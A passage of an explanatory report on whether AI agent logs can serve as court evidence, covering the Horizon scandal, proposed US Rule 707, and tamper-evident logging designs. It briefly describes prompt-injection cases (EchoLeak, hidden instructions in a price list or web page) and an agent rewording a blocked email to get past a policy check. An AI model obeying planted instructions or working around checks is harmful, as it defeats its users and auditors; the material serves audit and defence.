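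Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the minister, Baroness Levitt, seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to Parallel Parliament, he also asked for a matching change to the civil rules, which would matter more in a contract dispute. The bill became law on May 8, 2026, according to UK Parliament. The presumption still appears to be in force in December 2026.

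British governments of both main parties have resisted abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly, because computers now produce so much of the evidence in ordinary trials. In a speech published on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron quoted a former Conservative minister's warning that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Arbuthnot replied with examples from France and Germany that Levitt had sent him. In France, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must pass formal tests before a court relies on their output. He said criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt."

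A reform would also need to define which evidence it covers. The ministry wants to include what software generates, such as accounts from Horizon, and exclude what a device captures, such as photographs, texts and emails between people. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, recommended a similar distinction between a computer's direct output and its recordings of human action. Such a reform would not cover the manager's typed instruction, but it would probably cover the runtime's record of the tool calls. The agent's email to the supplier is harder to classify, because a model wrote it and a person received it.

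### Proposed Rule 707

US federal law has no such presumption, but Daniel Capra, a law professor who advises the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, argues in an April 2026 memo that it has a similar gap. He points out that the federal rules require reliability only for hearsay and expert testimony. Machine output is usually not hearsay, and if no expert testifies, Rule 702, which governs experts, doesn't apply either. A judge also can't use Rule 403, which covers unfair prejudice, to exclude a record simply because it seems doubtful. In one case, an appeals court held that a judge had made a legal error by excluding a birth certificate because he did not trust it.

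The committee's draft Rule 707 would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert witness, and Rule 702 would have covered the same content if a witness had testified to it. The judge could then admit it only if it met Rule 702's four requirements:

- It will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
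- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The party offering the output would have to show that it more likely than not meets all four requirements, which is a higher standard than the one for authentication. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would no longer be enough for output of this kind.

The draft exempts "simple scientific instruments", and the committee's note gives a mercury thermometer and an electronic scale as examples. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude results from systems whose workings nobody can explain, but a party could still get them admitted with validation studies that show a low error rate.

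Capra counted 59 public comments on the draft. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The Department of Justice opposed it, arguing that there were only a handful of anecdotal cases and that existing rules were adequate. A federal public defender replied at a hearing that prosecutors were already introducing such output through police officers who could not explain the tools. Other opponents thought the draft too lenient and feared that lawyers would read it as permission to use AI evidence without an expert. Capra insists that the current rules already allow that and that the draft would restrict it.

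The committee discussed the comments on May 7, 2026 but did not advance the draft. It chose to gather more input and scheduled a small conference with technical experts and practitioners for October 15, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. Capra had calculated in April that a revised version could take effect in December 2028 if it went out for comment that autumn, but the delay has pushed that date back by at least a year.

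### Would the rule cover an agent's log?

Several lawyers feared that the draft would cover ordinary printouts. One mentioned trucking logs, and another listed "automated electronic logs" beside dashcam videos and fetal heart monitors. Capra answers that the rule would not apply to "routine, non-evaluative data compilations", because a person who reported the same facts would not be giving an expert opinion. By that reasoning, most of the bracket trace would fall outside Rule 707, since it takes no expertise to report, for example, that the agent ordered 5,000 brackets at $11.40.

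The objection still has some force, because opponents of a log could argue over the wording in case after case. Capra accepts that "machine-generated" is politically unworkable and suggests "artificial intelligence" instead, using a 2020 statute's definition that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This would reassure lawyers who worry that the rule would cover faxes, but it might lead to more disputes over agent logs. An agent clearly fits the definition, and the supplier's lawyer could describe the whole trace as the agent's product. The buyer would then have to explain that ordinary software writes the log and the model supplies only some of its contents. The New York City Bar Association's suggested term, "machine-generated inferential evidence," would suit a trace better because it distinguishes what a machine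 infers from what it measures.

The agent's inferences could fall under the rule. Suppose the agent had written, before ordering, that $11.40 was a fair market price for steel brackets. If the buyer's lawyers offered that sentence to prove the market price, the model's output would be replacing an economist's testimony, and the lawyers would have to show that the model's method was reliable. The same would probably apply to a security tool's conclusion that an intruder had used the agent's credentials. Capra also expects courts to face AI-written summaries of voluminous evidence, which could include summaries of long traces.

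Proving that a language model's method is reliable may be difficult. In *In re Weber*, a New York case about a trust, an expert used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages. The court repeatedly entered the same prompt into Copilot and got a different figure each time.

The draft rule would probably not cover the model's note that the supplier had "confirmed that this price includes freight", even though the model may have invented the confirmation. Reading an email and reporting what it says takes no expertise, so Rule 702 would not cover a person who did the same. The draft rule would also do little to make the buyer prove that the runtime logs tool calls accurately. Adopting it would therefore change much less for a plain action log than supporters of a general reliability requirement want.

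### Would cross-examination have exposed Horizon?

Lawyers who favour the ordinary rules reply that the opposing party can already test a doubtful system by demanding documents and data through discovery (disclosure, in England), hiring an expert and cross-examining whoever vouches for the record. Britain's Ministry of Justice has defended the presumption on similar grounds. BCS, the professional body for computing, reports that the ministry blamed the Post Office convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and doubted that changing the presumption would have given further protection.

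This argument has some merit. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone cited the presumption against a subpostmaster. Disclosure and cross-examination did eventually expose Horizon's faults in the *Bates* trial.

But they had failed in earlier cases. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had a barrister and a computer expert at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon and cross-examined a Fujitsu engineer. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Lee Castleton defended himself in a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000, lost, and went bankrupt.

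The *Bates* claimants succeeded because there were hundreds of them and a commercial funder paid for the case. Even so, the Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors. An expert witness who commented on the *Post Office Scandal* article says parties usually resist such requests on the grounds that the material is irrelevant, confidential or too expensive to produce. Few companies would pay for litigation like that over a $57,000 order. The reply therefore works best when both parties are well funded and have access to the system, and worst when one side holds the evidence of its faults.

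Requiring proof of reliability might not have helped either, if courts had accepted weak proof. The same expert recalls that in one well-known case under section 69, a store detective vouched for a shop's computer. At the *Bates* trial, a Fujitsu employee stated in writing, almost in the words of the repealed section, that the computer had been operating properly at all material times. Cross-examination revealed that this was Fujitsu's standard wording. American Express had given a similar assurance in *Vinhnee*, and it failed only because the judge asked what supported it.

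A judge needs records to answer such questions. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who commented on Rule 707, suggested that courts consider whether a party can identify the model version that produced an output and provide tamper-evident records that would reveal missing or altered inputs. He argued that without these, it may not be feasible to judge whether the output is right.

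## The view that a log must be tamper-evident and independently witnessed

Several engineers have designed the kind of tamper-evident records for AI agents that Zaki asked for, because they suspect that whoever runs an agent can also rewrite its history. In *Notarized Agents*, the independent researcher Figuera (2026) points out that the software that misbehaves often also writes the trace, and that a company with something to hide can edit the trace before its customer sees it. Figuera proposes that the record be made, as a notary's is, by someone who was present but does not answer to the person whose acts it describes.

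With such a log, the platform vendor in the bracket dispute could not change the logged price from $11.40 to $10.50 without leaving a mismatch, and someone other than the vendor could prove the change.

### A hash chain over three records

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The designs below use SHA-256, which turns a record of any length into a 256-bit hash. Changing one digit of the record produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

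In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format, defines the link like this (simplified slightly):

```
prev_hash(N) = SHA-256( record(N-1) )
```

Because record N-1 contains the hash of record N-2, each hash depends on every earlier record. The table shows a chain for the bracket order, leaving out the email. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

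| Record | Content | Stored hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read price list: $11.40 | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Change contract price to $11.40 | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | Order 5,000 brackets at $11.40 | 9c07 | e52b |

Suppose somebody changes the price in record 2 to $10.50. The hash of record 2 becomes, say, 41d8, but record 3 still contains the old hash, 9c07. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

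If somebody deletes record 3, the order itself, records 1 and 2 still match, so the shortened chain passes the check. Editing record 3 would also go unnoticed, because no later record contains its hash. To catch either change, somebody needs a copy of that hash, e52b, from outside the log. If the platform had emailed it to the buyer at 2:17 a.m., the buyer could compare it with whatever log the vendor produced later.

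Somebody who controls the whole chain can hide a change by rebuilding the chain. After changing record 2, the forger writes 41d8 into record 3 and gets a new final hash, 7b60. The rebuilt chain passes every check, and the forger needs no secret to make it. An unsigned chain that one company keeps therefore protects against clumsy edits and outsiders with partial access, but not against the company itself.

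Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested both weaknesses on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They edited an event at each of ten positions, and the chain revealed every edit except the one to the last event. When they recorded a second, internally consistent version of events, the chain alone never revealed it. The second result is more relevant when the vendor is the suspect, because a vendor is unlikely to edit one record without also fixing the next.

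Hash chains also cause practical problems. A hash depends on the exact bytes, so an engineer who opens a log in a spreadsheet and saves it may break every link without changing any of the facts recorded. Sharif requires each record to be written in a standard format before it is hashed, and forbids using a spreadsheet export as the authoritative copy. Privacy law can also force a company to erase a record in the middle of a chain. Sharif would replace the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so the chain can still be checked. A company could abuse this to hide an inconvenient record, although the tombstone would show when the missing event happened and what type it was.

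### Signatures and trusted timestamps

A digital signature adds a secret that a forger would need. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a secret key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the result:

```
signature = Sign( secret key, e52b )
Verify( public key, e52b, signature ) = valid
```

One signature on the last hash covers all three records. A forger who rebuilds the chain ends up with 7b60 as the last hash and cannot sign it without the secret key. But if the vendor holds the key, it can sign the forged chain as easily as the real one. The supplier's lawyer would then ask who could use the key instead of who could edit the file.

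A trusted timestamp makes it harder for the vendor to rewrite the log later. Under the usual standard, RFC 3161, the vendor sends a hash to a timestamping authority, a separate organisation that adds the time and signs the two together:

```
token = Sign( authority's secret key, e52b + "2026-11-13 02:17 UTC" )
```

The authority never sees the log. Its token proves that a log with this final hash existed by 2:17 a.m. If the vendor rewrote the log in December, it could not get a November token for the new version unless the authority colluded.

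A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain date. If the buyer first timestamps its export on December 1, the timestamp does not show whether anyone edited the record during the previous 18 days.

### Merkle trees

A chain is inconvenient when a party wants to prove a single record. To connect an early record to a trusted final hash, a checker needs every record in between, and on a busy platform many of those could concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Take all four tool calls, with h1 for the price list, h2 for the contract change, h3 for the email and h4 for the order:

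```
root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )
```

To prove that the order belongs to the tree, the buyer hands over the order record, h3 and H(h1, h2). The supplier hashes the order to get h4, combines it with h3, combines the result with H(h1, h2), and compares the answer with a root lodged earlier. The supplier learns nothing about the contents of the other three records.

Such a proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, or log₂ N hashes for N records, rounded up. A tree over 1,048,576 records has 20 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the proof takes 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof.

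Merkle trees also make public transparency logs practical. Anyone can add an entry to such a log, but nobody can remove one unnoticed, because independent witnesses sign each new root. The web already uses these logs to track the certificates that identify websites.

### Receipts from the agent's own runtime

The simplest place to create a receipt is the agent runtime. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, has the runtime write one after every call. It contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, a count of results and a few extracted facts, such as a price. The runtime then computes a tag:

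```
tag = HMAC( secret key, id | tool name | input hash | output hash | time )
```

HMAC is a hash that only somebody with the key can compute. The model has no access to the key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that did not happen. When the model reports to its user, the software compares the report with the receipts. If the bracket agent had told the purchasing manager that it renewed the contract at $10.50, this comparison could have exposed the error.

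Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 91 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean responses. It did better on invented tool calls (94.2 percent) than on misstated counts (87.6 percent).

These receipts are less useful against a dishonest vendor. HMAC uses the same key to make a tag and to check it, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. For the supplier's expert to check the receipts, the vendor would have to hand over the key or run the check itself. Figuera objects that the runtime belongs to the operator, so its receipts offer no defence if the operator is compromised. Basu lists the count among the protected fields, but the printed formula leaves out both the count and the extracted facts, so a careful checker would compare them with the original output.

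Basu set out to catch a model's mistakes, not a company's lies, and for that purpose the design seems sensible.

### Receipts from the service that was called

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's call, rather than the caller, signs the record. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it on a transparency log. The owner can later find the receipts by searching for the token's hash. Neither the agent nor the platform vendor holds a key that could be used to forge a receipt.

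The receipts in the bracket case would be only partly independent. The supplier's systems would sign the receipts for the price list and the order, and the buyer's database would sign for the contract change. Of the services involved, only the email vendor has no stake in the dispute. The receipts would still be useful because each would make it harder for the party that signed it to change its account later. For example, a supplier that had signed for 5,000 brackets at $11.40 could not easily claim that the order was for 6,000.

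The buyer would have to keep the order data, because a hash can only confirm data that somebody produces. The receipts would also provide no evidence of the 5 percent limit, since no outside service received the manager's instruction.

Figuera acknowledges that a service can collude with the operator or issue a second receipt for an old event, and that an action involving no participating service leaves no receipt. A log's operator could also return only ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. Publishing receipts on several logs would make such omissions harder. Figuera also suggests that chosen services send "heartbeat" receipts every few seconds so that a gap would be noticeable, but has not built this.

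Adoption is the biggest obstacle. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026 and concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts until a regulator requires them, a payment network makes them a condition of settlement, or customers will pay extra for them. Figuera scores seven competing systems as lacking receipts signed by the called service, but that may be too harsh on Signet, whose servers, by Figuera's description, sign their responses with their own keys.

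### Hashes on a public ledger

Bindschaedler and colleagues let the operator keep the log but make it commit to the contents in public. Their recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of, for example, 100. It then combines the tree's root, M, with the result for the previous batch:

```
R(t) = H( M(t), R(t-1) )
```

The recorder posts this 32-byte value to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy. The operator keeps the events and can encrypt them, then release the key to a single event when an auditor asks for it. In the tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and alternative history when it had the posted values to compare against.

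The operator can still rewrite events until it posts the batch, so smaller batches are safer but cost more. For 100,000 events on a cheap network that runs on top of Ethereum, Bindschaedler and colleagues project a total cost of $2.30 with batches of 100 and $22.95 with batches of ten. Posting the same events on Ethereum itself in batches of 100 would cost $6,885. The projections combine measurements on a test network with assumed fees.

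At one event per second, a batch of 100 can leave an event unposted for up to 100 seconds. The bracket agent probably produced events much less often. Its run would not have filled a batch, so the record of the order might have waited for hours before the recorder posted anything. Closing each batch after a fixed number of events or a fixed time, whichever comes first, would solve this.

The main argument for a blockchain is that parties who never agreed on a neutral record-keeper can still check each other's logs. If they have agreed on one, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. The buyer and supplier could name one in their yearly contract. Even without an agreement, a court can hear evidence about how a timestamping authority works, so the blockchain's advantage is probably smaller in litigation than the paper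 suggests. The buyer would also have to prove which blockchain account belonged to the recorder, and the ledger alone cannot establish that.

| Design | Who could forge a record | Measured time | Size per record | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | Anyone with the runtime's key | About 12 ms per response | Not reported | Constructed scenarios |
| Figuera | The called service, or a thief with its key | 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to check | 467 bytes | A laptop and a simulated log, without network delay |
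| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The operator, until it posts the batch | 0.048 ms per event, about 30 ms when a batch closes | 512 bytes | Mostly synthetic events, plus 38 from real coding agents |

The order in the mock log entry took 640 milliseconds, so none of these delays would matter much. Getting other companies to take part is the harder problem.

### Two drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts two draft proposals for a common format. A draft expires after six months at most, and the IETF tells readers to cite it only as "work in progress." The IETF lists the March 2026 version of the Sharif draft as an individual submission. Sharif revised it in August, and the new version expires on February 19, 2027.

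Besides the hash chain, Sharif's draft includes optional signatures and timestamps, and suggests storing a hash of each session elsewhere. At low levels of trust, the agent may record its own actions. At higher levels, a separate component, such as a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, should write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif reasons that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out, but that is true only if a company other than the vendor runs it, since a gateway run by the vendor is subject to the vendor's incentives.

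In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose signing a whole session as one package, including its messages, tool calls, results and any available reasoning. They want the package to keep its value as evidence for a long time and as it passes between custodians. The first version of the document expired on August 29, 2026.

A signature on the finished package does not reveal edits made before signing, so a long session would go unprotected until its end. The signature also does not cover the package's label, which contains the session's identifier, the vendor's name and the start time. A checker should rely on the times inside the package instead.

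A court could read the $11.40 price in a record that uses the format of Birkholz and colleagues. Sharif forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log and keeps only their hashes, so with that format the court could read the price only if somebody had saved it separately.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature shows that a record has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the record was true or complete. If the runtime had wrongly logged 500 brackets, the signature on that record would still have been valid.

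In Basu's results, 98.7 percent of the responses that the software rated "fully verified" were correct. Most of the rest had valid receipts but were wrong because the tool had returned bad data. More elaborate cryptography cannot ensure that an answer is true either. A zero-knowledge proof, which takes minutes per query, can show that a particular model produced a particular output without anyone rerunning the model, but Basu notes that the output can be false even when the model computed it correctly.

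In the Horizon scandal, lodging hashes of transactions with an outside party could have revealed whether Fujitsu's staff later altered the stored records. It would not have revealed the bugs, because the system would have hashed figures that were already wrong.

Ensuring that a log is complete is at least as difficult. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. Their recorder protects only the events that reach it, so an action that bypasses it leaves no entry. They also accept an older principle from the security researchers Schneier and Kelsey that nobody can trust the entries a machine writes after an attacker takes control of it. Hardware that proves to outsiders which program it is running would make a bypass harder, but they leave that to future work.

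Comparing records from different sources can reveal some omissions. Figuera proposes checking the agent's trace against the receipts from services, since a call that appears in only one needs explaining. In the bracket case, the supplier's order record and the delivered email already allow a rough version of this check without cryptography. Witnessed logs would probably add the most where no other company keeps an ordinary record, such as when an agent changes a file on the vendor's own machines.

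### Why signatures age

Most US states allow four years to sue over a sale of goods, so the bracket log might not reach a court until 2030 or later. By then its signature may be weaker evidence, because a signature is secure only as long as nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. Anyone who learned how to do that could forge a log, date it November 2026, and sign it so that it looked just as genuine as the original.

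This risk became more pressing in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The agencies did not name the systems and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

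Cryptographers looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for. The list includes most elliptic curves, which are the mathematical basis of many common signatures, but not the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that the smaller 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384.

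Google then decided that, from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' keys that use the P-256 curve (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). These authorities vouch for websites by signing their certificates. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that the change applies to the authorities' keys but not to websites' own, and that private authorities a company has added to Chrome are exempt. Hurst counted about 23 percent of unexpired web certificates as affected, and took Google's decision as support for Valsorda's reading.

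There is little evidence that P-256 has actually been broken. In *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, Martin (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard of a break from a "reliable source" but did not know the details. Cryptographers also call a system broken when it is merely weaker than its designers intended. Martin adds that Google may simply be following the NSA's guidance. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who saw no indication that the browser makers believed a practical break existed.

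Chrome's rule concerns websites and will not invalidate the signature on any agent log. But the only signature method in Sharif's draft uses P-256, and Figuera's receipts use Ed25519. Both rely on 256-bit elliptic curves that worry Valsorda. A weakness in those curves would not affect hash chains, Merkle trees or Basu's HMAC tags, which do not use elliptic curves.

For new logs, the remedy is a stronger algorithm. Valsorda recommends moving to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature, as soon as possible. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. ML-DSA may eventually be broken too. It relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and Anthropic has published theoretical results that it said "lower our long-term confidence" in some of them. Signing with two unrelated algorithms is safer, because a forger would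 have to break both. Figuera describes a commercial product from Attested Intelligence whose design includes both Ed25519 and ML-DSA.

Old logs need a renewed timestamp. The log's keeper takes the log with its original signature and timestamp, hashes them together, and gets a new timestamp that the authority signs with a newer algorithm:

```
new token = Sign( authority's new key, H( log + old signature + old token ) + "2026-12-20" )
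```

Suppose somebody learns to forge P-256 signatures in 2029. A court in 2031 could still rely on the log's original signature, because the new timestamp token proves that the signature existed in December 2026, before anyone was known to be able to forge one. Signing the log again in 2031 would only show what the log looked like in 2031. The keeper has to renew the timestamp before the old algorithm fails, and again before the new one does. This need not cost much, because one timestamp on a Merkle root can cover millions of logs.

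Figuera deals with stolen keys in a similar way. If a service reports its key stolen, owners should still accept receipts that the public log dates to before the key was revoked. They should ignore the dates in the receipts themselves, because a thief could write any date there.

The buyer could renew the timestamps on its own copy of the bracket log without the vendor's help, as long as the export includes the original signature.

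## Which actions and details the record must contain

A valid signature on the bracket log would not help the buyer if the log never contained the price. A record can be incomplete because an action is missing, or because an action's entry lacks the details needed to work out what happened. Nian and colleagues propose a separate measure for each failure.

### Action Coverage Rate and Record Fidelity

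Both measures start from a list of the actions that matter to an audit, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries and human approvals. Whoever deploys the agent draws up the list. The definitions are:

```
ACR = |{s in S_rel : F(s) is not empty}| / |S_rel|

RF  = (1 / |S_cov|) × sum over s in S_cov of
      |F_obs(s) ∩ F(s)| / |F_obs(s)|
```

S_rel is the set of relevant actions, and F(s) is the set of fields about action s that an auditor can recover from the record. S_cov is the set of relevant actions with at least one such field. F_obs(s) is the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct the action's outward effect, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record Fidelity (RF) is the average share of needed fields that the record preserves for those actions.

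If the night-shift colleague did approve the higher price but the platform logs only tool-call metadata, the log would not show the approval. Which fields the record needs is a matter of judgement, and the supplier's expert might choose different ones from those below.

| Action | Fields needed | Fields in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price list | Tool, time, item, price returned | Tool, time | 2/4 |
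| Change the contract | Tool, time, status, item, new price | Tool, time, status | 3/5 |
| Email the supplier | Tool, time, status, recipient, text | Tool, time, status | 3/5 |
| Place the order | Tool, time, status, item, quantity, unit price | Tool, time, status | 3/6 |
| Approve the price | Person, time, decision, call approved | None | Not covered |

```
ACR = 4 / 5 = 0.80
RF  = (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.55
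```

If the platform had also stored what each call sent and received, RF would rise to 1, but ACR would stay at 0.80 because the approval would still be missing. The buyer can also raise RF to 0.775 after the event by adding the delivered email and the supplier's order record. These additions count because a field is recovered if any entry in the record preserves it.

An RF of 0.55 suggests that the log is about half adequate, even though it contains no prices, because the formula gives the time of a call the same weight as the disputed amount. Calculating ACR requires the true number of relevant actions, which the parties may dispute. For example, the same log has an ACR of 4/4 if the colleague never approved anything. Both measures therefore work best in a test run, where the tester knows what the agent did.

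Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the platform logged. This result matters more for a lawsuit than either score. For example, an auditor cannot check the manager's 5 percent limit without both the old price and the new one.

### How complete existing logs are

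Nobody seems to have published ACR or RF scores for the main commercial platforms. Nian and colleagues examined only open-source software and did not calculate either score for any deployed system. They scanned the code of six well-known agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and found 617 security problems, 44 percent of them critical. In most cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect at best, because a tool that runs a dangerous command may still log it accurately.

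They compared 11 earlier proposals for testing, controlling or auditing AI systems, and none met all their conditions for an audit. Retries, fallbacks and approvals were among the details that existing tools most often left out. Without these, a log of successful calls can hide how the agent reached its result. In one of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log omits the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the final email was routine or a way around the check.

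*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) suggests why such gaps arise. The paper examines ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with about 136,000 lines of code. ZeroClaw had a standard component for reporting events, but 68 of its 200 source files bypassed it and wrote log messages directly. Code for human approval was spread over 17 files, only one of which belonged to the approval module. The framework had no structured audit trail of its tools' actions. One framework can't represent the industry, but when each developer adds logging by hand, some will probably forget.

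More detailed logging can add little delay. Aegis, a tool by some of the researchers who wrote *Auditable Agents*, intercepts each tool call and records its full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

### The fields and the facts they prove

The table lists the details that a record of the bracket order would need.

| Detail | What it helps to prove |
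|---|---|
| Who gave the instruction, and its exact words | Whether the manager typed the 5 percent limit |
| The account, permissions and spending limits in force | Whether the agent had authority to accept $11.40 |
| The model, its version and its settings | Which software made the choice, and what an expert should test |
| The data the agent read | Whether the supplier's list really showed $11.40 |
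| The data the agent sent | What the agent offered, accepted and ordered |
| The reply to each call | Whether the supplier's system took the order |
| Who approved, when, and which call | Whether the colleague agreed to this price or to something else |
| Errors, refusals and retries | Whether the agent worked around a block |

Most of these also appear in the recommendations of *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. The paper looks for causes in how developers built the system, in the circumstances of the task, and in the agent's own errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution, then works out what information would confirm or rule out each cause. It aims to prevent further incidents, so it asks for more than a court would usually need, including documents about how the developer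 trained the model. No court or regulator has to accept its list, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls this kind of analysis "nascent" in AI safety.

The record must include the data the agent read, which is easy to overlook because it usually comes from somebody else. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private information. Public notices described the flaw, but outsiders could not tell from them how or why the agent complied. Investigators would have needed the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the agent's outputs. Suppose the supplier's price list had contained hidden text telling agents to accept any price. That would greatly change the buyer's case, but the supplier could have removed the text the next morning, so only a copy of the page as the agent received it would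 prove the text had been there.

Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep details about the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. If the supplier's cart already held 1,000 brackets from an earlier session, a request to add 4,000 would have produced an order for 5,000. The log of the call would accurately show a request for 4,000 but mislead a reader about the size of the order.

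The model's version and settings matter mainly because an expert may want to repeat the run. The vendor may have updated the model or the surrounding software several times before trial, so the expert also needs a log of those changes. The seed setting controls the random choices in a model's output, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing it only makes the same result more likely. Ten repeat runs could show that the agent tends to ignore the limit, but not that it did so on November 13.

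Besides a name and a time, an approval record must identify the particular call that was approved and count how often the agent used the approval, so that the log shows whether one approval covered several actions. This can happen when an agent retries a call or resumes work after a crash. If the ordering service had timed out and the agent had ordered again, the buyer could have received 10,000 brackets from a single click.

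### When the agent loses an instruction

The model may not have been able to see the 5 percent limit when it placed the bracket order, although the explanations so far have assumed that it could. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long runs the runtime replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark in which compaction methods kept on average only 17 percent of the constraints users had set.

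A tool-call log would look the same whether the model disregarded the limit or never received it, but the difference could decide who ultimately pays. If the platform's summary dropped the limit, the buyer might have a claim against the vendor, even if the buyer still owes the supplier $57,000.

Shah and Kathrotia argue that the record should therefore cover each point where the runtime moves information, as well as the calls themselves. They illustrate this with a chain of five failures:

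1. The agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction.
2. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary omits one of the user's constraints.
3. The runtime saves material from the page in the agent's long-term memory.
4. In a later session, the agent retrieves that material and takes a forbidden action.
5. The runtime restores the agent's files to an earlier state, but the server running the model keeps data from the cancelled session, which can influence later decisions.

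A conventional log might contain only the forbidden action, in a session where nothing else looks wrong. An auditor has to connect records from two sessions and several kinds of storage to trace that action back to its origin.

Shah and Kathrotia propose one record format for all such transfers. Each record contains the time, session, responsible person and any approval in force. It also identifies the inputs and outputs, with hashes and a label for how far the source can be trusted. The remaining fields list the checks the software ran, the user's constraints still in force and, for an action or a restoration, the saved states involved. The full text stays in a separate protected store, which the company must also preserve.

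They tested the format on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault, against two simpler records.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The test favored the new format, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of faults that they had designed it to catch. They have also not yet tested it on live production systems. Their results with fields removed are probably more informative. Each removal lowered the share of faulty runs in which they found the exact step. The share was only 48.3 percent without the links between inputs and outputs, 65.0 percent without approvals and saved states, and 83.3 percent without the comparison of text before and after a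 rewrite. So the most valuable addition to a tool-call log may be a note of which earlier data each action relied on.

The records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one usually took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Checking whether a reworded summary still contains the user's limit takes longer because it requires another call to a model, and the model can be wrong.

Shah and Kathrotia caution that finding the technical cause of a failure is different from assigning legal responsibility. A record could prove that compaction removed the limit without settling whether the vendor had promised to preserve it or whether the buyer should have enforced it in its own database.

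### What platforms log by default

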